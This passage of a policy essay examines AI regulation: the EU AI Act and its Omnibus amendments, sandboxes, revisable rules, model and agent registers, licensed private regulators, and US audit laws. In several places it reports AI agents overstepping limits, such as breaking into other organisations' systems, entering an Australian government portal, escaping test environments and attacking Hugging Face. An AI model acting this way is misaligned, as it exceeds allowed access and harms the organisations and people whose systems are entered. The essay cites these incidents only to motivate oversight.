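She is right that a new date cannot repair a badly designed rule, but the Omnibus changed more than dates. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it, and need only take measures to support their learning. This weakens one of the few duties that directly concern what reviewers know. But deployers may now process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to look for bias. A welfare agency in the EU with a model like the one used by Britain's DWP could then check for disparities by ethnicity or disability, which the DWP did not measure in its 2025 assessment. The delay may also help if the remaining standards arrive during 2027.

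*The AI Omnibus*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the EU should have worked on guidance, resources, standards and enforcement instead of reopening a settled compromise before its most important safeguards had begun to apply. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law project at Saarland University, complains that the Omnibus makes piecemeal technical amendments that even specialists struggle to follow. These critics disagree with Raposo about whether the Act burdens companies too heavily, but they share her view that the EU left the practical work undone. The Act's protections for job applicants will begin to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission's draft.

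### The case for waiting

If lawmakers often picture AI wrongly, they might do better to wait before regulating it. A chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, accepts rules against failures that have a credible technical basis but opposes rules against harms that remain conjecture. Such rules can limit the experiments that would show whether the danger is real, and so prolong the uncertainty used to justify them. Engineers also build products around the rules, and those designs can outlast a repeal. Established firms benefit because they are organised and visible, while the people who would gain from a product that nobody has built yet can't lobby for it. An ambitious law can also persuade politicians that they have dealt with AI while duller, real problems go unnoticed.

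An older argument holds that general law is usually enough. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared a special law for the internet to a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve horse sales or injuries from horse kicks, he argued, but lawyers understand them better by studying contracts and injuries than by studying horses. European judges have since ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores under data protection law, without needing the AI Act. Huq would similarly apply a 1976 ruling about schools to officials who rely on AI.

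Currie and colleagues reply that general principles are not enough because AI systems are too opaque, too autonomous and too deeply embedded in important services. This is unpersuasive as a general claim, since a court can make an opaque system's owner explain it. The reply is stronger in particular cases. British hacking law, for instance, requires proof that a person intended to gain access and knew they had no permission. Prosecutors would struggle to prove this against developers who never expected their agent to leave its test environment.

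The criticism that rules are speculative also applies to some more than others. When the EU classified hiring and welfare systems as high-risk, algorithms had already harmed people in Australia and elsewhere. Loss of control over a model was more speculative in 2024, but lawmakers still required providers of the most advanced models to assess that risk. Two years later, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were breaking into other organisations' systems. If the EU had waited for such evidence, it would only have been starting to draft a rule. Because the duty already existed, the AI Office could demand documents within weeks of gaining its powers.

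The engineer's own remedy is an observatory with technical staff, access to data, reports of incidents and near misses, and direct contact with bodies that can act quickly. It would need many of its powers before the harm occurred. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already documented, and an observatory without a legal right to prompt reports would have waited just as long. So the two sides mainly disagree about which rules should come early. Collingridge's dilemma suggests starting with rules that are easy to undo. A government can drop a reporting duty in a day, but firms that have redesigned their products to satisfy a technical requirement can't easily change them back. Supervised trials and laws with built-in review dates also make it easier to change course.

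Some harms can't be undone, and a reporting duty comes too late to help the first person whose private data an AI agent publishes. When the worst outcome is permanent and a restriction is easy to lift, lawmakers have a good reason to restrict first, even with little evidence.

### Which pace matters

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations change more slowly than models do, and that this will govern the pace of AI's effects. They therefore reject a premise behind much of this debate, that the speed of AI research determines how fast society changes. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. Two of them had compared AI to electricity and the internet a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

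If they are right, a doubling time of 3.6 months greatly overstates how fast a welfare regulator has to move. A department that takes three years to buy, test and introduce a model gives its supervisor three years to prepare. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google support this view, since even the companies that build the models get less from them in daily work than the benchmarks suggest.

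The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on adoption. OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government portal though no Australian agency had decided to use it. Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for such harms. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence. In the Australian case, it might have meant protecting the portal better and checking the inbox more than once a day.

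Kapoor and colleagues also disagree with people who would slow AI to protect existing institutions. Slowing down can provide valuable time, they write, but keeping the status quo should not become the aim. In their example, AI speeds up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Many people end the argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. One could ask the same of the EU's standards bodies and national governments, whose missed deadlines delayed the high-risk rules more than any new model did.

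## Foresight, sandboxes and rules built to be revised

Governments can also narrow the gap by preparing for a technology before they have to regulate it. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, calls this anticipatory governance and divides it into foresight, experimentation and learning. A government works out what may be coming, tries out products or rules on a small scale, and changes its rules based on the results. Governments are known to be weak at the last step. The OECD's *Regulating for the future*, which reviews rulemaking in a group of mostly wealthy countries, describes a "regulate-and-forget" mindset and finds that governments still lag in evaluating rules after they take effect.

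### From signals to scenarios

Officials start a foresight exercise by collecting signals, which are early signs of change in research, products or markets. They use interviews, surveys and workshops to ask experts which signals matter. They then write several plausible scenarios and check how well existing or draft rules would work in each. Ahern reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre planned to do this check as a "pre-mortem", testing a draft rule against a series of difficult scenarios to see where it would fail.

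Suppose a welfare department had tried this in 2024, when early AI agents could already browse the web and run code. Its officials might have written one scenario in which caseworkers use agents to contact landlords and another in which a foreign company's agent breaks into a benefits portal. For each, they would have asked which rules apply, who would find out and who could stop it. In Australia, officials working through the second scenario might have found that outside warnings went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. They could have fixed that without knowing which company's agent would break in, or when.

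Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, highly capable but unpredictable systems cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. In another, AI falls short of expectations. It is hard to show that the scenarios changed a decision. The government launched its AI Safety Institute at about the same time, but the institute grew out of an existing taskforce.

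Ahern considers the EU's AI Act one of the most striking results of foresight, because EU leaders called for urgency about AI as early as 2017. Foresight may well have helped the EU legislate early. But the arrival of ChatGPT showed that a government can correctly predict that a technology will matter and still expect the wrong products.

The influence of foresight is easier to trace in #Blockchain4EU, a project on another technology. The Joint Research Centre built physical prototypes of possible future uses of blockchain, a kind of shared digital ledger. The European Parliament acknowledged the project in a 2018 resolution, and the project influenced a Commission programme to fund blockchain applications for small firms. However, this account relies on an article by two of the Centre's own staff, and funding a technology is usually an easier decision than restricting one.

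Ahern argues that a foresight unit should not have to produce new rules to prove its worth, since the right decision may be to wait and watch. That is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because the unit can count both action and inaction as success. An independent evaluation of the Joint Research Centre recommended that the Centre collect data on its effect on regulation. A parliament could also ask a unit to publish its scenarios, then check a few years later which ones came close to what happened and whether officials had acted on them.

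### How an AI sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a new product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one for financial technology in 2016. The idea came from Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025).

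The amended Article 57 of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*) requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other member states. Firms choose whether to apply. Spain admitted 12 of the 44 firms that applied in its first round, and the degree of innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the selection score. Draft Commission rules would let small firms take part for free and allow authorities to recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

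Once admitted, the firm agrees a plan with the authority for a limited period of development and testing, which can include supervised tests in real-world conditions. The authority advises on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and on how to comply with the Act. If the authority finds a significant risk and no effective way to reduce it, it can stop the test and must then inform the AI Office.

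At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and what both sides learned. Bodies that later check the product must take the report "positively into account", but unlike following an official European standard, the report does not create a legal presumption that the product complies. Ahern therefore expects that large firms with good advisers may skip the sandbox, while start-ups may find the free guidance worth having.

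A participant that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox. If a data protection authority or another regulator actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance, it cannot impose fines under its own law either. But the ordinary law still applies, and the participant remains liable for any damage to other people.

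For now, the second protection is probably worth more than the first. The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, so a firm testing a hiring tool today faces little risk under them, whereas data protection law already applies. A sandbox that opens on the August 2027 deadline will have only four months before those rules start, and Spain took more than three months to go from its call for applications to its first tests.

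### What sandboxes have taught so far

In mid-2025, Ahern found that Spain had the only working AI sandbox under the Act. Five other countries were building one and four had announced plans. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, still used that count in April 2026. The common EU rules were also late, and the EDPS (2026) was commenting on a draft in March 2026.

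The Spanish sandbox opened in April 2025 with systems including a credit-risk tool, a facial recognition system, a tool for transcribing emergency calls and a system for checking job applications. According to Marcelin, the experience allowed AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, to publish its compliance guidelines that December. Firms outside the sandbox benefit too, because they can use the guidelines. But the guidelines explain how to follow the rules, and a firm could comply fully without anyone learning whether the rules protect people.

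A trial can also test a rule. Ahern gives the example of Transport Canada, which let flight schools train pilots in light sport aircraft, a practice its rules normally prohibited. The agency collected data on reliability, emissions and noise to decide whether to change the rules permanently. The AI Act's sandboxes mostly keep existing rules in place, so they are better at showing whether a product complies with the law than whether the law works well.

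Sandboxes could still produce evidence about human oversight, for instance by testing an employer's reviewers with planted errors. That would require the employer's participation, but Article 57 is addressed to providers. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the Act, points out that every duty must ultimately work within the organisations that carry it out. An authority that tests a system only with the provider's engineers would not learn how well a tired caseworker oversees it.

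The best-known evidence in favour of sandboxes comes from finance. Cornelli and colleagues (2024), whose research Ahern cites, found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised more capital, possibly because investors had fewer doubts about the law or treated admission as a seal of approval. But raising capital is weak evidence that a firm treats its customers well, since a firm that left the sandbox, raised millions and then mis-sold loans would still count as a success.

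To find out whether a sandbox protects the public, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and accidents at participating firms with those at similar firms outside it. Spain's 32 rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one, because the authorities picked the 12 participants on merit and the numbers are small. Ahern says that research on the effects of sandboxes is scarce, and that policymakers have reported mixed results even on competition, which sandboxes are meant to increase.

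The economist Randall Kroszner has argued that sandboxes work for products that spread slowly. Employers adopt a hiring tool one by one, so a regulator that finds a fault in a test with one employer can warn the rest. A general-purpose model may reach hundreds of millions of people soon after its release, and its provider may replace it before the exit report is ready. The AI Office may now open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, but small firms get priority, and the products that spread fastest usually come from large firms.

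Participants can also capture a sandbox, so that the regulator serves their interests instead of the public's. Officials who have spent months helping a product to market may be slow to find fault with it later, and in Spain the sandbox is part of the agency that supervises AI. Countries also hope to attract AI companies, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Ahern warns that firms will seek out the easiest sandbox, and that taking part can mislead customers into thinking a product is safe.

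Other lessons may never become public, because the authority can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees. Confidentiality encourages firms to be open with the regulator, but it also keeps their competitors, customers and critics from learning about failures. Each authority must publish an annual report, or extracts from it, covering incidents, lessons and any recommended changes to the Act. The Commission has to take these reports into account only "where appropriate". If it also had to reply to each recommendation in public, outsiders could at least see which ones it had rejected and why.

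### Four ways to make a rule revisable

Legislators can also write laws that are easier to change. A review clause requires someone to examine a rule at set times. An expiry date ends a rule or a power unless someone renews it. An amendable list lets an agency change part of a law, such as the uses that count as high-risk, without a new act of parliament. A code of practice puts the detail in a separate document that experts or companies can rewrite. The AI Act uses all four, and they differ most in what happens when nobody acts.

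| Device | Example in the AI Act | Who can make the change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Banned practices | Parliament and member states, by a new law | The rule stays as it is |
| Expiry date | The Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act | Parliament or member states, by opposing renewal | The powers continue for five more years |
| Amendable list | High-risk uses | The Commission, subject to objection | The Commission's change takes effect |
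| Code of practice | Code for general-purpose models | Expert drafters and the AI Office | The code stays as it is |

The Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites this duty in explaining the new ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent. Parliament and the member states still had to pass a law to add the ban, which took effect 28 months after the Act entered into force. They might have acted even without the review clause, since the harm was plain and widespread.

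An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because the rules lapse if they do nothing. The EU set a time limit on its pilot rules for trading securities recorded on shared digital ledgers. Ahern describes a three-year trial, starting in March 2023, in which firms could apply for exemptions from existing financial law. The EU's securities regulator had to report on the trial's risks, costs and benefits and recommend whether to continue it.

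Expiry dates suit exemptions like these better than protections. If legislators are deadlocked when an exemption expires, the ordinary law applies again, whereas a deadlock over an expiring safety rule leaves people without protection even though nobody decided to remove it. The AI Act avoids this danger for the Commission's amending powers, most of which run until August 2029. The powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects, so the expiry date is closer to a review clause.

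An amendable list is usually the quickest of these ways to change a binding rule. The Commission can add or remove high-risk uses, or change the computing threshold used to identify the most advanced general-purpose models. Its decision takes effect if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend to six. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was fast for a European law.

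Quick rule changes leave firms less certain about what to build. A company that spends two years developing a product outside the high-risk category could see it reclassified as high-risk shortly before launch. Postponing a rule can also be unfair. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, firms that had paid to be ready on time lost out to competitors that had waited. Legislators can soften a change by exempting products already on sale, as the AI Act does for many older systems, but then the new rule may not apply to the systems that prompted it.

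### The code for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes furthest in allowing for revision. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe how a company might meet the Act's broadly worded duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

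The code applies only to companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still had to obey the Act. If the Commission has judged the code adequate, signatories can rely on it to show how they meet their duties, though this does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies that do not sign have to show how they meet their duties some other way.

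The AI code is stronger than a purely voluntary promise. The OECD cites X, formerly Twitter, which left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation in May 2023. A company that left the AI code would lose a convenient way to prove compliance, but it would still have the same legal duties. Because those duties are broad, the company and the AI Office would then have to argue about what each one requires.

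Updating the code does not require a new law. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, must regularly evaluate whether the code is achieving its aims, and the AI Office can bring people together to revise it. If new evidence showed that agents often escape from test environments, drafters could add detailed precautions while legislators were still arguing over whether the Act covers research. This flexibility worries companies, because a signatory cannot be sure that the methods it adopts this year will satisfy the next version.

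Under the original Act, the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a type of decision on which a committee of member states votes. The Omnibus abolished that option in 2026 because codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses a code after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and must publish its assessment. This saves time but removes a vote by representatives of elected governments, and the code may matter more than its legal status suggests. If the largest providers follow it and the AI Office uses it to judge their work, it defines in practice what the law requires of them.

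Companies were bound to influence such a text because they know the most about their models, so Oleart and Flores Moleón's warning about capture applies here. Independent drafters reduce this risk without removing it, since they can reject a company's wording but may be unable to check its claim that a stricter test is technically impossible.

### What parliaments give up

Each of these methods moves choices, some of them major, away from elected legislators. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit many of the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products, including human oversight under Article 14, where other EU safety law protects people at least as well. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection. Deciding whether two sets of rules protect people equally well takes more than technical judgement, since a patient and a manufacturer of medical devices may disagree about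 it.

Parliament can veto this kind of change but cannot amend the Commission's text, and the veto is hard to use. An objection needs a majority of all members, or 361 of 720, so members who are absent or abstain in effect support the Commission. In an ordinary first-reading vote on a law, by contrast, the supporters need a majority of the votes cast.

Defenders of delegation argue that legislators cannot debate every threshold and test method, and that a law they cannot update will stop protecting people. EU law tries to limit delegation by letting the Commission amend only "non-essential elements" of an act. The principle is sensible, but it is unclear which elements count as non-essential. Adding a use to the high-risk list protects more people, while removing one takes safeguards away from people who had them. A legislature could therefore let an agency add protections quickly but require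 a vote before it removes any.

Under the Omnibus's other safeguards, the Commission should consult experts while it prepares a change and send documents to Parliament and the Council at the same time as to national experts. Either Parliament or the Council can revoke most of the delegated powers at any time. For experiments and joint drafting, Ahern recommends transparency, a wide range of participants and seats for people who represent the public interest. But a seat does little for a group without the money or staff to use it. A large AI company can send an engineer and a lawyer to every workshop, while a charity for benefit claimants may have one person covering all of technology policy.

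Ahern also suggests that regulators should rarely describe a change of course as a mistake. In her view, the only real failures are arguably to prepare badly or to ignore the lessons of an experiment. This would encourage officials to try things and admit when they don't work. But a claimant who lost a month's rent under a trial rule would reasonably call the rule a mistake, and would want to know which official or minister was accountable for it.

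## Registration and licensed private regulators

A government can revise its rules promptly only if it knows which AI systems exist and has someone competent to test them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that lawmakers should arrange for both before they decide what developers may do. She proposes registers of advanced models and AI agents, and a market of licensed private regulators. She calls these legal infrastructure, meaning the institutions and procedures that produce rules and put them into practice.

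### A register of models

States already register cars, companies, pesticides and medical devices. Registration lets officials see what exists and who is responsible for it, and they can revoke a registration as a penalty. Hadfield found no such register for AI models in the United States, although China registers algorithms and chatbots. Since then, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to file registration-style disclosures, name a contact and help fund the scheme, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

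Under the design that Hadfield first proposed with two colleagues in 2023, a developer would have to register its most advanced models before deploying them in a country. The entry would record:

- how much computing power and data went into training, and the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training)
- what kind of data the developer used and where it came from
- which tests the developer ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

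The developer would not have to pass any test, but would be penalized for an incomplete or false entry. The initial threshold was just above GPT-4, the largest model then available. Hadfield and her colleagues chose it because officials knew little about larger models, and did not claim that danger begins at that size.

Only the government could see entries in the register, as with tax returns. Hadfield wants officials to learn about the technology from the register, and leaves public transparency to other laws. Companies might disclose more under this arrangement, but researchers and campaigners could not check the disclosures.

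The EU's AI Office already receives much of this information. Hadfield's more original idea is to require any business that buys a model, or a service built on one, to check that the model is registered, much as employers check that new recruits have permission to work. A regulator could then halt a model by suspending its registration, since customers would be legally required to stop using it. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that its rivals had not tested for, the regulator could suspend the rivals' models until they had. Suspension would work even against a foreign developer that ignored the regulator's letters. No British regulator can halt such a developer's model today.

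The off-switch would have limits. Software might need to check a model's registration each time a customer used the model, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers should have to check at all. The register would cover only models that developers want to deploy, and the OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was internal. A suspension would also stop a model's useful work, so a regulator might hesitate to order one once thousands of businesses depended on the model.

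### A name and address for agents

AI agents create a problem for courts. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 chairs and nobody pays. To sue, the supplier needs a defendant and an address for serving legal papers. If a company had placed the order, a public register would give both, but agents have no equivalent register. Hadfield cites a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an agent has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online. The agent might sign supply contracts, hire people and set prices, and everyone it dealt with would need to know who is legally responsible for it.

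Hadfield's second register would therefore be public and would give each agent a lasting identity, linked to a person or company that a court could summon. Legislators would still have to decide whether the user or the developer of the underlying model should pay for damage. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued directly, as companies can. They would then need assets or insurance to meet claims, because otherwise a business could run its riskiest dealings through an agent that couldn't pay.

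A regulator could also remove a misbehaving agent from the register, and businesses required to check it would stop dealing with that agent. This works for agents that trade openly, but it would do less against break-ins, because an intruder does not need to show its registration. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face did not know whose they were, and a register would have helped only if the models had carried an identifier they could not remove.

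### How a regulatory market works

Someone still has to test the registered systems. Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that private firms do this under public licence, an idea they first published in 2019. Clark has since co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

They want to fix two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislators and officials cannot turn aims such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments usually leave this to standards bodies, which may leave it to the companies. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a business sets its own objectives for fairness and assesses its systems against them.

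Private regulators create a democratic deficit when they choose between competing values, because voters cannot remove them. This mattered little in 1836, when a private American institute wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing riverboat explosions, but people disagree about what makes a hiring tool fair. The public may also be unable to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 international standards on AI, under terms that forbade them to share the texts. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that standards used in EU law must be free to read, but industry experts still write most of them.

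In a regulatory market, the government would set the required outcomes as a number (such as a maximum accident rate) or as a principle. It would license several private regulators that could show their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The private regulator would write the detailed requirements, test its clients and penalise breaches. A client in good standing with its private regulator would be in good standing with the state. The government would audit the results and could restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

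Private regulators would compete on cost and convenience, but they are not supposed to compete on how much protection they provide, because the government sets that. Hadfield and Clark expect the profits to attract engineers and investors who would not work for a ministry and who might build AI tools to check other AI systems.

Parts of this system already exist in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers, subject to a government agency's approval, and can expel brokers that break them. But it has no competitors, so the government could hardly shut it down. Hadfield wants several private regulators in each field so that the threat of closure is believable.

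### Two regulators and an audit

Suppose a country has 40 regional welfare offices that use AI to help decide claims. A licensing authority, separate from the welfare ministry, requires that no more than 5% of refusals be wrong. It also limits wrongful payments, because an office could otherwise meet the first target by approving almost everyone.

The authority licenses two private regulators, Alder and Birch. Both promise to have independent officials decide a sample of refused claims again. Alder picks the files at random, while Birch charges less and, once it has its licence, lets each office pick its own files. Most offices choose Birch.

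A year later, the authority draws 400 refusals at random from each regulator's clients. Experienced officials decide them again without seeing the original decision or the AI's output.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Client offices | 15 | 25 |
| Wrong refusals, as the regulator reported them | 4% | 3% |
| Wrong refusals in the audit | 16 of 400 (4%) | 44 of 400 (11%) |
| Likely range for all its clients (95% confidence) | 2.5% to 6.4% | 8% to 14% |

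Birch has clearly failed, since even the bottom of its range is above the 5% limit. If its clients refuse 50,000 claims a year, about 5,500 of those refusals are wrong, 3,000 more than the limit allows. Alder has probably met the target, but the authority would need a larger sample to be sure.

The authority could bar Birch from taking new clients and require it to choose files at random and have the offices it regulates reopen old refusals. If the next audit were just as bad, the authority could revoke Birch's licence. But with only two competitors, that would leave Alder regulating all 40 offices, and the authority would find it much harder to punish Alder.

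### Competing to be lenient

Birch's behaviour resembles that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies to rate them and could shop around for a better rating. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

Hadfield and Clark raise this case themselves and answer that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally supervised them. In a regulatory market, a private regulator that neglected its public targets to please clients would lose its licence and therefore all its business. Its competitors would have a reason to report it. The government would also have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

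This threat deters only if it is likely enough to be carried out. Suppose leniency earns a private regulator an extra profit of g a year, and its licence is worth L. Leniency is then profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is greater than about g/L. If Birch gained £1 million a year by being lenient and its licence were worth £10 million, that chance would have to exceed 10%. If the authority audited each regulator once a decade and usually only warned offenders, the chance would be far lower.

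In a second cautionary case, the US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark note that government inspectors had repeatedly reported weak oversight before the crashes. They would replace self-certification with independent firms, but accept that the government would still need its own money and technical staff, and that no scheme can make up for a lack of political will.

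That is a large concession, because a government too weak to regulate AI companies may also be too weak to regulate their regulators. Hadfield replies that judging results is easier than prescribing methods. She is right about the welfare offices, where an official can review a claim and decide it again without knowing anything about the model.

Another remedy is to change who pays the evaluators. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic published a policy framework in June 2026 that suggests public or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Pooled funding would remove most of the temptation to please a client, but it would also weaken the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark rely on to fund better tests.

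### Too few firms, and aims that resist targets

Only a handful of companies build frontier models. With five developers and three private regulators, a regulator that lost a single client could lose much of its income. Hadfield and Clark admit that competition would be difficult to sustain if there were only two or three developers. They suggest capping each regulator's market share, making it easy for companies to switch regulators and letting regulators seek licences in many countries. International licensing would help in a field such as facial recognition, which has many suppliers, but it would not create more frontier developers. The scheme therefore suits employers, banks and welfare offices better than it suits companies such as OpenAI.

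Measurement is also harder at the frontier. Wrongful refusals are common enough to count, but a year without an AI-assisted biological attack is very weak evidence that models are safe. Hadfield and Clark would start here with the principle that the government licenses firms whose red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model do harm, gives "high confidence" that the model would not help terrorists make a biological weapon. A public panel of experts would decide what that standard means and tighten it over time. This is sensible, but with no results to count, the panel would have to judge the quality of the tests. The government would then need much of the technical skill that the scheme was meant to let it do without.

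Some values are hard to express as targets. Statistical measures of bias can conflict with one another, and Hadfield would have the government choose one and set a limit. That would put the choice under public control, but a numerical target can also obscure a political question. A Chinese standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, but the contentious decision is which questions belong in each group.

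Hadfield and Clark reply that an outcome can be a principle, and that private regulators could find new ways to apply it. In one of their examples, a regulator asks jury-like panels of ordinary people whether a facial recognition system treats different groups fairly, and each country decides whether to accept that method. But the vaguer the principle, the more the private regulator decides what it means, which brings back some of the democratic deficit. A claimant's right to a respectful hearing would be hard to protect this way, because even though an authority could survey claimants, a regulator paid by the welfare offices would write most of the rules about how staff should treat claimants.

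### What legislators have enacted

California has adopted part of the idea. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who check AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

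The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of a company's AI controls under state law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove offenders. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), officials estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

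SB 813 does not require companies to hire a verifier. Its sponsors had wanted the law to do more. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, the first version gave certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. A later version would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards, which the California Chamber of Commerce opposed, arguing that no seven people could know enough. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm. That is an improvement on the first version, under which a lenient certificate could have protected a careless developer from claims by the people it injured.

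Illinois, by contrast, made audits compulsory. Its law of 6 July 2026 is the first in any US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a summary of the auditor's findings. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but business groups told California's legislators that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked such standards.

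Congress came closest to a regulatory market with a draft bill in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre would have licensed verifiers, and large developers would have had to hire one twice a year. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| | Must large developers hire an auditor? | Does the government approve auditors? | What does the auditor check? |
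|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | Yes, by licence | Requirements designed to achieve public outcomes |
| California | No | Yes, by registration and designation | Risks, and controls needed to comply with state law |
| Illinois | Yes, every year | No | Compliance with the law, and internal controls |
| Federal draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Yes, by licence | Compliance, and whether risk management is adequate |

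Hadfield and Clark proposed to remedy the democratic deficit by having the government set measurable outcomes, but none of the three American measures requires this. An auditor in Illinois could truthfully report that a developer had followed its own safety plan, even if the plan accepted a risk that most voters would reject.

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the federal draft led to a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it includes independent audits and duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congress had not passed such a law by September, when Newsom called for national rules as he signed California's bills. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, according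 to Fathom (2026), which also sponsored SB 813. Ohio and Connecticut have considered their own schemes.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that California's laws are a first step towards a system with more required audits. Registering auditors before requiring more audits makes sense, because a duty to hire an auditor achieves little if anyone can claim to be one. It is also slow, since the register may not open until almost 28 months after Newsom signed the law.

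### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence to work on commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and prove their competence. The profession would write binding technical and ethical standards for each field. An engineer who fell below them could face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise.

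Chinmayi Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosis and prediction, some within four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, and judged none of them ready for patients. Hospitals were already using them, so an audit after release would have come too late. A licensed engineer might have refused to ship such a tool, and could have told an impatient manager that shipping it would end the engineer's career.

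Sharma and Hadfield both doubt that government can keep up alone, but they disagree about whom to trust. Sharma would move power from companies to engineers, who would regulate themselves. That might help with the technical deficit, since engineers know the systems best, but it would do little for the democratic deficit, because voters have no more say over a professional body than over a standards committee. Hadfield and Clark would let elected governments choose the outcomes and private firms decide how to achieve them.

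Licensing also requires agreement on what a competent engineer should know. Doctors can draw on a long record of clinical trials, but Hadfield argues that there is not yet an established science of evaluating AI models or reliably reducing their risks. Licensing would be easier to justify as a way to prevent the kind of mistake made during the pandemic, such as testing a diagnostic tool badly, than as a way to ensure that engineers can predict what a new frontier model might do. Because big teams build large models, it could also be hard to decide whose licence to take away.

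California's register applies a version of professional licensing to auditors, who are fewer than engineers and whose names appear on their reports. Licensed accountants who audit AI systems are exempt from some of the new independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board has long dealt with conflicts of interest, but it will need new expertise to judge whether an accountant tested a model properly.

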